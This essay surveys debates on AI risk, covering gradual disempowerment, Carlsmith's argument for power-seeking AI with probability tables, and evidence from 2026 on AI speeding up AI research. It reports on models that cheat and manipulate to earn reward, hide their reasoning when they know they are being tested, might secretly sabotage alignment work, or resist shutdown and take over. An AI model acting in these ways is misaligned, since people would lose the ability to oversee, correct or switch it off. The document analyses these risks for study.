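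Honest advice doesn't remove competition, either. An aligned assistant could truthfully tell a factory owner that replacing the staff would raise profits, and that if every owner did this, ordinary people would lose their political influence. The owner would still do better by replacing the staff, whatever other owners did. Millions of firms would find it far harder to agree to hold back than a few dozen leaders would, so preventing this would take a government still willing to act for its citizens.

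The notes also try to make the best case for the other side. In this scenario, about 20 companies in several rival blocs develop advanced AI, and hundreds more adapt it for customers. Many customers prefer an AI that flatters them and plays down distant dangers, so companies sell more of those. People come to think it is fine for AI to use a growing share of the world's resources for its own purposes. Those who still want the truth become a shrinking minority. The technical means to make AI truthful may exist, but too few people choose to use them.

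Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) objects that humans as a group were never in control. One person has always been helpless against a united society, but societies rarely unite against one person. The post predicts that checks and balances will last, because AI systems in China and America are unlikely to conspire and cheap copies of advanced models should keep power spread out. This argument is reassuring about a coup or a worldwide alliance of machines, but less so about gradual disempowerment, because it relies on competition. Cars displaced horses without any conspiracy, and more competition among car makers would not have prevented it.

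### Whether the change would really be gradual

Accounts of gradual loss of human influence may depend on a sudden break that their proponents don't emphasise. Kasirzadeh's account is explicit about this, since its collapse needs a triggering event. Kulveit and his co-writers say that incremental progress is enough, but the pressure on institutions to serve people might not fade at an even rate. In Korinek and Suh's model of automation, wages can rise while machines do only part of the work, then collapse as machines take over the rest. If political leverage followed wages, people could gain power for years and then quickly lose most of it as the last essential jobs were automated, including those of the police and the people who repair the machines.

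The danger would then depend on something close to strong AGI, so people who expect AI to remain a tool for decades have less reason to fear it. The danger would also be harder to see coming, because people would take rising wages as proof that nothing was wrong.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points to another possible weakness in the story, which is most distinctive if AI stays somewhat misaligned for years without trying to seize power. During that time, people would set millions of AI systems to work on alignment. These systems might solve the problem, or they might secretly sabotage the work, which would turn a gradual loss of influence into a deliberate takeover.

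Jedlička expects a social upheaval first. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which expecting very powerful AI leads people to change how companies develop it or governments control it, possibly before it exists. The votes against data centres in November 2026 are a small example of people acting early. He admits that such an upheaval could fail and entrench the people it was meant to remove.

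If people matter to institutions mainly because institutions need them, one remedy is to preserve that need. A country could require human judges and officers, or keep enough trained people to run its power stations without AI. This would cost money, and rivals that didn't do the same might pull ahead. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also warns that refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, and compares such a refusal to letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions. A country could hand over decisions and still keep the power to take them back, but a parliament that votes to dismiss its AI advisers needs people who can switch them off and take over their work.

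## Misaligned superintelligence and human extinction

People who fear misaligned superintelligence think a capable enough AI would stop anyone from switching it off, so a country that had handed decisions to it could not take them back. They think such an AI could take power from humanity to pursue a goal nobody meant it to have, even without a terrorist, a dictator or a slow decline in human control. It might then kill everyone, either because people were in its way or because it had no reason to keep them alive.

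The argument has five premises:

1. People will build AI far more capable than themselves.
2. Its goals will not reliably be the ones its makers intended.
3. Many different goals make power and survival useful.
4. Such an AI could defeat human attempts to stop it.
5. Nobody could undo the failure.

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave an early argument for the first premise in the 1960s. He argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such work could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Thorstad 2024, *Against the singularity hypothesis*). Nick Bostrom set out the third premise in a 2012 paper and developed the whole argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

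Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrated the second premise in 2019 by imagining that people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it gives tumours to every living person, because that is the fastest way to test its drugs. The people had asked for a cure and for speed, but left out everything else they care about.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave a much more detailed version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He explains that this danger differs from an ordinary industrial accident. Unlike radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, an AI that sought power would work against the people trying to contain it, and might plan better than they could.

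### Whether people will build it

Some people expect AI progress to stall before it becomes dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Russell comparing them to people driving towards a cliff who expect to run out of fuel first. The comparison gives a good reason not to rely on a stall, but it doesn't show that progress will continue.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts Good's intelligence explosion in particular. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so later ones take more work to find. A billion dollars of drug research produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. A single slow step, such as building a chip factory, can also hold up the whole process. He also points out that exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains in chess ratings and similar measures.

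The chess evidence is weaker than it looks. On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, a difference of d points implies, ignoring draws, that

odds of winning = 10^(d/400)

A program that gained 400 points every ten years would improve linearly, but after thirty years it would be a thousand-to-one favourite against its original version.

Thorstad's other doubts are stronger, but the first premise doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Carlsmith puts little weight on rapid self-improvement. He is concerned with AI that makes and carries out plans, understands what power over people would allow it to do, and outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* also accepts the critics' point that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but argues that self-improvement could credibly bring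 changes that matter for safety in a short time.

By late 2026 AI was solving problems that the best mathematicians could not, and companies were selling agents that carried out long tasks on their own. In November, Paul Christiano said there was no evidence that AI development would slow within the next four years (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). The first premise has become hard to doubt, except that people could still decide not to build anything much stronger, or rely on collections of narrow tools that don't plan.

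### Whether its goals would be the intended ones

The second premise rests on Alexander's point against Pinker, that training by reward can give a model goals its developers never intended.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes some small examples of misalignment. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. That reward was badly chosen. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, as its trainers wanted, but when they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests. This second kind of failure, called goal misgeneralisation, is harder to catch because the agent does well throughout training.

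Thorstad thinks we can learn little about advanced AI from these examples because the systems were so simple. A language model has a great deal of information about what people value. He told GPT-4o to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked if it would consider giving everyone tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

This objection works against stories in which a brilliant machine misunderstands its instructions, but a model can understand what people want without pursuing it, as a fraudster can understand honesty and still deceive people. Developers also train models to give acceptable answers, so a good answer to a moral question is weak evidence of what a model would do when acting badly would advance its goals.

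The evidence from 2026 is mostly about how models behave. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano said that current training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He considers the available remedies promising but partial.

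So AIs do have unintended goals, and greater intelligence hasn't removed them. Thorstad's better objection is that misalignment would have to be severe to threaten humanity. An AI that cared slightly too much about green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous one would have to care far too little about people losing their power, or care so much about something else that it would accept that loss. Christiano thinks the agents that broke into Hugging Face went through almost the same steps as a takeover attempt would. But he notes that they lacked the two traits Thorstad wants evidence of, since they didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

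### Why an AI would seek power

Getting money and computers and avoiding being switched off would help an AI whether its goal was to cure cancer or to make paper clips. Bostrom calls such aims convergent because they help with a wide range of final goals. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

Thorstad accepts that power is useful but doesn't think it follows that AI systems would seek it. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Defenders of the argument for extinction have to show that many AI systems would seek power *to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity*, which is a much stronger claim than that they would find power useful.

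Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put the idea on a mathematical footing in 2021. They defined the power an agent has in a state s as its average ability to get what it might want from there:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect by starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. The average is over the goals the agent might have, and γ sets how much the agent values later rewards compared with earlier ones. They proved that, in a precise sense, states with more options give more power under most assignments of rewards. Being switched off leaves only one option, so most assignments favour staying on.

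In a simplified case, an agent can reach one final outcome by switching off and nine others by staying on. If its preferences were assigned at random, its favourite outcome would be one of the nine 90% of the time.

Thorstad replies with a trick he calls Dreamland. He replaces the single "off" outcome with a hundred harmless ones, in which the agent counts sheep forever in slightly different ways. By the same count, the agent's favourite outcome would be in Dreamland 100 times out of 109, or 92% of the time. If this would work, people could solve the problem by giving AI these extra options. If it wouldn't, because a sensible agent would see that the dreams are much alike, then counting outcomes doesn't predict behaviour. Thorstad adds that he could rob, blackmail or murder an old lady instead of helping her across the street, but the number of bad options doesn't make him likely to choose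 one.

This is a convincing criticism of the theorem as evidence about real AI, because training doesn't assign preferences at random. But it weakens the third premise less than it may seem to, since Thorstad refrains from robbing the bank because he cares about other things. The second premise concerns whether AI would have such scruples and whether they would survive when nobody could punish it. An AI would have a reason to hold back if it cared about people, but not if it cared only about its score.

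### Whether people could stop it or recover

The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that existing systems could not make humanity lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do that, AI would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what it does, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

Christiano thinks an AI takeover might not take long. He defines a takeover as a situation where AI systems decide what happens on Earth and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one ordinary person opposing the US military. He expects that in about four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think much faster. They could take over using hacking, political persuasion, robots and new weapons.

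Carlsmith adds some less obvious advantages. Copies of one AI might coordinate better than any group of people. Threats of retaliation might not deter an AI that had no territory to strike and had backed itself up elsewhere. An AI could also gain much of its power peacefully, by selling useful services or paying people to work for it. But he doesn't think an AI would be certain to win. Experiments and factories take time, people built the world's infrastructure for their own use, and defenders might have AI of their own.

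An old argument compares humans facing superintelligent AI to chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive, but notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can shape the AI they build.

The fifth premise is partly true by definition, since nobody recovers from extinction. The dispute is about what happens beforehand. Carlsmith finds it plausible that people would first see and contain smaller failures, such as AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure. Frightened governments might then do things that seem impossible now. Accidents have already helped turn countries such as the United States away from nuclear power, and people have mostly chosen not to clone human beings.

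*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out the opposing case, that a misaligned AI would conceal its aims until people had lost control. The incidents of summer 2026 are evidence that some systems misbehave before that point. They are less reassuring about the most capable systems, since an AI that was good at hiding its aims would not appear among the known incidents. A warning also helps only if people act on it, and Carlsmith thinks competition could prevent them from doing so.

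### Carlsmith's six probabilities

Carlsmith asked how likely it was that AI would cause an existential catastrophe in this way by 2070. He divided the question into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The table adds two columns, one with the first five probabilities ten percentage points lower and one with them ten points higher.

| Premise, given those above it | Lower | Carlsmith | Higher |
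|---|---|---|---|
| People can build capable AI that plans and understands power | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 30% | 40% | 50% |
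| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 1.8% | 5.1% | 12% |

His own figures multiply to

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Changing the probability of one premise by ten points makes little difference. Raising the third to 50%, for example, brings the product only to 6.4%. But raising each of the first five by ten points more than doubles Carlsmith's answer, and lowering each by ten points cuts it to about a third. His own low and high estimates gave results from about 1% to about 40%.

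He gave the third premise only 40%, partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems and companies to have reasons to be careful. He gave the fourth 65% because he expected warnings first, but also expected some irresponsible developers to ignore them. On the fifth, a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would be terrible but still very far from the end of human power. On the last, he left a 5% chance that a future run by such AI would turn out well.

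In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to above 10%. Events since then bear most directly on his first two premises. If both are now certain and nothing else changes, the product is

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

The other figures should probably change, though. He noted that fifty years was a long time to learn how to control AI's objectives, but capable AI has arrived with most of those years still to come.

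### Whether many steps make the answer too low

Some of Carlsmith's critics think his method biases his estimate downward. People hesitate to call anything 99% likely, so they give 90% even to steps that are nearly certain. Ten steps at 90% multiply to about 35%, while ten at 99% multiply to about 90%. Dividing the same claim into more steps would then make it look less likely. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

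People also find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose there is an even chance that the world handles AI competently or incompetently. Two things must go wrong, and each has a 10% chance in the competent world and a 90% chance in the incompetent one. Each has a 50% chance overall, so a careless forecaster multiplies them and gets 25%. The right answer is

0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 41%

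because the first failure is strong evidence that the world is incompetent, which makes the second more likely.

Carlsmith treats the product of his premises' probabilities as a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two, because a catastrophe could also happen in a way his premises leave out. To check for bias, he restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is a weak test, because he already knew his first answer.

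Nate Soares objects to asking what has to go wrong, and would instead ask what has to go right. If survival requires four things, each with an 80% chance given the others, humanity survives 41% of the time and the risk is 59%. Multiplying can mislead here too, by making survival look too unlikely. Which framing is appropriate depends on whether any one of several independent protections could save people, or all of them have to work. Carlsmith also points out that a one-step argument can hide how much it assumes. The objection is a good reason to distrust a very low estimate that comes only from multiplying many middling guesses, but it doesn't establish the right one.

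### Near-certainty and substantial probability

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, state their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The claim is about what would happen if anyone built superintelligence with anything like current techniques. They don't claim that anyone will. The total risk depends on both:

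P(catastrophe) = P(someone builds it) × P(catastrophe if someone builds it)

leaving aside catastrophes of other kinds. Somebody who puts the last figure at 95% but thinks there is an even chance that governments will prevent superintelligence puts the total at about 48%.

Yudkowsky and Soares dislike p(doom) partly because a single number doesn't distinguish people who think the world can't prevent a catastrophe from people who think it can but won't. They make this objection in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of If Anyone Builds It. If everyone mistakes the second group for the first, people may stop trying to prevent a disaster they could have avoided. The same page denies that Yudkowsky is 99.999% confident of catastrophe, and calls that degree of confidence insane.

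Other alarmed researchers give lower figures, though for different events. Hubinger puts the chance that everyone dies within ten years at more than 10%. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio put the chance that AI will be catastrophic at around 20%. Christiano thinks the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes the actual chance is lower because people won't do that.

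Some of these figures are closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's than they look, because they include the chance that nobody builds superintelligence in the period they cover. If Hubinger thought there was a 50% chance of superintelligence within the decade, his 10% would imply a risk of at least 20% once somebody built it. That is still far below Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty.

The second premise accounts for most of the difference. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers grow an AI more than they design it, and cannot specify or inspect the goals that training produces. In their view, an AI with goals even slightly different from the intended ones would have no use for people, and its indifference would be enough to kill them. Christiano agrees that current methods fail in worrying ways, but thinks that better ones might work and that an AI takeover might not kill everyone. In 2023 he gave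 a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, but a 20% chance that most people would die in that time.

Someone who grants the first premise and wants to be 95% sure of the conclusion needs nearly 99% confidence in each of the other four. The evidence on how models behave is reason to take the second premise seriously, but researchers have too little experience with AI near the human level, and none with AI far above it, to justify 99% confidence. That lack of experience also makes a figure close to zero hard to defend.

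### What the AI 2027 scenario can establish

*AI 2027* describes one way misaligned superintelligence could lead to human extinction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, led the project, and Scott Alexander summarised it in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten.

In the story, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes human level around the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. China steals the leading American model, and the two countries race, cutting corners on safety and automating most of the economy by about 2029. If the AI is misaligned, it could move against humans as early as 2030, once it can survive without them. If it is aligned, control passes by default to a few dozen technology owners and American officials, who are too divided to become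 outright dictators.

Alexander called this roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, so the team thought events would more likely go slower. The team's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. By November 2026, its forecasters had moved their dates earlier again and expected AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027, as the blogger Zvi reported.

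A scenario like this can show that the premises fit together without anything impossible happening or anyone acting stupidly. It also helps people find where they disagree, which they can fail to do for years when the argument is abstract. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute that most of the economy would be automated by 2029, while LeCun would object that nobody has to build an AI that wants to take over.

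A detailed story can't show that its events are likely. If a story has twenty steps, and each has a 90% chance given the ones before, the whole story has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of happening. Adding detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true exactly as written. For the same reason, a wrong date in the story or a theft that never happens wouldn't refute the general argument.

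Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster adds some weight to his predictions. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he wrote a forecast of the next five years that Alexander considers remarkably accurate. But he expected a rise in AI-made propaganda that Alexander says had not appeared by 2025, and he predicted that AI would first beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years later than it did. One good forecast is a reason to read his next one carefully, but it is weaker evidence about superintelligence, which nobody has a record of forecasting.

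### Only one try

Engineers normally learn from failure, as they did with aircraft. People who hold this view think the problem is that developers of a superintelligence may not get that chance. If humanity could not recover from the first serious failure, developers would have to show that the system is safe before they build it.

Testing alone can't do that, even in the best case. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, a tester can be about 95% confident that it fails less often than 3/n of the time. After 3,000 clean tests, that limit is one in a thousand, which is far too high for a system that will make millions of decisions when one failure could kill everyone. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in use as in tests.

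That assumption is already doubtful. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it. When they told the model that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers reported that they could not judge the model's safety, but OpenAI still released it. A dangerous model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would pass those tests just as a safe model would.

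Testing weaker systems first should teach developers something. But no weaker system has a real opportunity to take over, so a test can't show directly what an AI would do when it had one. Developers would need some other reason for confidence, such as being able to inspect a model's goals or prove something about how it will behave. Christiano is working on a theoretical alternative at the Alignment Research Center, which he leads, in case today's methods fail completely.

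LeCun would answer that nobody could have shown a turbojet to be safe before building one. People who fear extinction can accept the comparison and conclude that nobody should build superintelligence yet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that no company can solve the problem by stopping alone, because its rivals would continue. Christiano wants to slow down until security and alignment are good enough. According to Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks that if a company built very powerful AI and then paused to find out whether it was safe, there is a good chance that somebody would steal the system or the methods for building it.

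## Whether AI that improves AI would change everything quickly

The calm and the alarmed disagree most sharply about what will happen once AI does AI research. Narayanan thinks earlier technologies are a good guide to AI only until something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which this happens, and AI goes from being very good at programming to superintelligence in about a year because it does the research itself. Carlsmith's argument for extinction doesn't require such rapid change, but if change were slower, people would have more time to notice trouble and deal with it.

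The pace also matters to people who worry about lost jobs or would-be dictators. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out that a sudden burst of progress would leave less time to prepare for either.

In weak recursion, AI helps with AI research by writing code and running tests, while people choose what to try and decide whether it worked. In strong recursion, AI runs the research, including choosing the questions and judging the results. Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, told Transformer that perhaps only "double digits" of top human researchers drive the biggest advances today. A company whose AI matched those researchers could run thousands or millions of copies of it.

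Everyone in this debate accepts that weak recursion is happening. But strong recursion would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, because each advance could still be harder than the last, even if AI did all the research. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, expects AI to eventually improve itself without human help, but he doubts that this will lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

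### When gains fade and when they run away

Suppose a company doubles its AI's capability and puts the better AI to work on research, which leads to r further doublings. Those lead to r² more, and so on:

total doublings = 1 + r + r² + r³ + …

The sum never exceeds 1/(1 − r) if r is below 1, but it has no limit if r is 1 or more. The table shows how many doublings accumulate, counting the original one as the first round.

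| r | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 10 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 7.4 | 26 | No limit |

Five doublings make something 32 times as large, so even a loop that fades can bring a big change. Twenty-six doublings make it about 67 million times as large. But there is no agreed unit of capability, so the value of r depends on what people choose to measure.

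The model also leaves out time. With r at 1.2, ten rounds would give governments ten years to react if each round took a year, but only ten weeks if each took a week. The value of r can change too. It falls as researchers use up the easy ideas and rises as AI takes over more of the work.

Companies also add chips and staff, which would improve AI even without the loop. If those additions alone produced one doubling a year, the loop would eventually raise the pace to 1/(1 − r) doublings a year. With r at 0.5, AI would improve twice as fast and stay at that pace. Evidence that progress has doubled in speed therefore doesn't show that it will keep accelerating.

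Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three stages, which make it easier to see where limits might come in. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. If a doubling at the start of each stage gives a, b and c doublings at its end, then

r = a × b × c

With invented values of 2, 0.5 and 0.8, their product r is 0.8 and the gains fade. If b rises from 0.5 to 0.7, r is 1.12 and the gains keep growing.

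Limits on computing power mainly affect b. Researchers test ideas by training models, and a faster thinker waits just as long for the same training run. If half of a project's time goes on such runs, and nobody can shorten them, infinitely fast researchers would only double its speed. AI researchers might choose better experiments or learn more from each one, but a company with a million of them would still have to ration its chips.

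People disagree a great deal about how much a boost to AI developers' productivity would speed up AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes an estimate by Anthropic that doubling overall progress would require a boost to its staff's productivity about ten times larger than the one it had observed. If the observed boost was fourfold, as the title supposes, doubling progress would take a fortyfold boost. If the speed of progress is proportional to productivity raised to the power b, then b would be about 0.19, since 40^0.19 is about 2, and a fourfold boost would speed up progress by only 30%. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, thinks a fortyfold boost would do much more than double progress.

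### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence of how strong the loop already is. Staff at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, including test scores for unreleased models and figures on training, computing power and staff numbers. They also held about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, and METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

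METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is for well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade. METR called it highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Outsiders can see only part of the evidence, a combined score on many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from every developer. The lower figure may mean that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, or that its rivals had tuned their models more closely to the tests.

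The philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at 1.4, but by different reasoning. His objection, as Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If that jump explains part of the rise, faster research explains less of it. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores, the only part Anthropic didn't redact, were never METR's main reason for its conclusion.

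METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration in AI progress. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Progress sped up around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, which fits that guess. Anthropic's staff also said that AI had made them much faster. In informal polls, some put the gain as high as twelvefold, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up an employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

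Almost all of this was still weak recursion. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. By August, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish, up from almost none earlier in the year, but people were still supervising it. METR also looked for shortages of computing power, data or new ideas that would slow progress over the next twelve months, and found none that seemed serious. It was not confident in this finding, because its understanding had changed several times as more information came in.

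Nobody outside can check the most important parts of the study. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to check but said that full publication risked handing rivals "a roadmap" for going faster. His worry is reasonable if the loop is as strong as METR thinks, but readers still have to take the 80% on trust. METR also said that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of the removed evidence.

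Anthropic had promised stronger security and monitoring once AI was helping it make two years' progress in one, so it mattered whether progress had doubled or only nearly doubled. In August the company reported a speedup of less than a factor of two, but Rodriguez says METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic later said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had crossed its line. Nobody could have said exactly when, because the estimated speedup had an error range of 1.3 to 3.

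### The forecasts move to 2027

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

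They calculate that METR's figures imply progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. In *AI 2027*, progress reaches that speed five months later. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. Several simpler methods also point to 2027 or 2028. For example, extending the recent pace in a straight line gives the end of 2027, while extending what staff say about their own productivity gives mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because much of it depends on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic.

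The project's dates have moved a good deal in both directions. In April 2025 its writers thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later. By the end of 2025 they had adopted a model with longer timelines. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a slight change. Changing a forecast when new evidence arrives is good practice, but if one report can bring a forecast forward by a year or more, another could plausibly push it back.

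Some people who share the alarm make weaker claims. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Davidson treats METR's study as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. He thinks the study refutes the strongest claims about bottlenecks, because progress roughly doubled in speed while the chip supply grew no faster than before. A chip shortage could still slow progress later, and some new methods may work only in larger training runs.

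The simple model supports Davidson's caution. If a loop that has settled down makes progress 1.7 times as fast, r is

1 − 1/1.7 ≈ 0.41

which is well below 1. The real loop may not have settled, since each improvement takes time to lead to the next, and r has probably been growing as AI takes on more of the work. METR's result therefore can't rule out an explosion, but it doesn't show that one has begun.

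### Evidence that the loop is weaker

Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If his measure of strength corresponds to r, then r is between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI should be speeding up progress by only 11% to 25%. He published that estimate in September, before METR's study, and the two are hard to reconcile. If METR is right about AI's contribution, the loop would need to be only about 2.4 times as strong.

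OpenAI's own numbers are closer to Naam's. Its best models have gained 16.4 points a year on a general index of capability since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year in an outside estimate that starts in late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is only 17% faster. But METR's comparison period began in March 2024, and progress had already sped up by the end of that year. The research group Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Part of the difference between the two companies may therefore come from where each comparison starts. Epoch AI's finding also shows that one good new method can speed up AI progress without any loop.

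The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas compared AI progress with what companies spend to get it. According to the economist Noah Smith's blog, Noahpinion, they found that AI has been improving faster, but each further gain has cost more than the last. They also fitted an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that new ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find, which in Davidson's terms means a low c. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam writes that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, but that their analysis leaves open how much of it came from AI. METR ruled out only one of those inputs as an explanation, the computing power used for training.

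In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents, working without help, completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied widely by task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI warned that staff may also have changed which tasks they handed over as the models improved.

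Naam prefers to measure the longest task that AI can complete 80% of the time. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, whereas estimates based on standard tests would suggest several hours. Some of the gap arises because METR measures a task by how long it takes a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist in that system might be up to ten times as fast. But Naam's gaps are more than thirtyfold. He also finds that the 80% task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

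### Why both sets of findings can be true

METR measured how fast models improve on well-specified tasks when AI and people work together. OpenAI and Naam looked at how often AI succeeds without people on a company's real research work, which is messier and harder to grade than a standard test. A company could improve rapidly on the first measure while its AI remained poor on the second.

Checking makes an enormous difference to how far an unreliable worker can get. Naam notes that OpenAI's models succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. If a project needs twenty such steps in a row, the chance of getting through all of them is

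0.86²⁰ ≈ 5%

If a test reveals every failure and the AI can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, each step then succeeds 98% of the time and the whole project about 67% of the time, even though the AI is no more capable than before. A computer can often provide the test in mathematics or programming, but in messy research a person has to.

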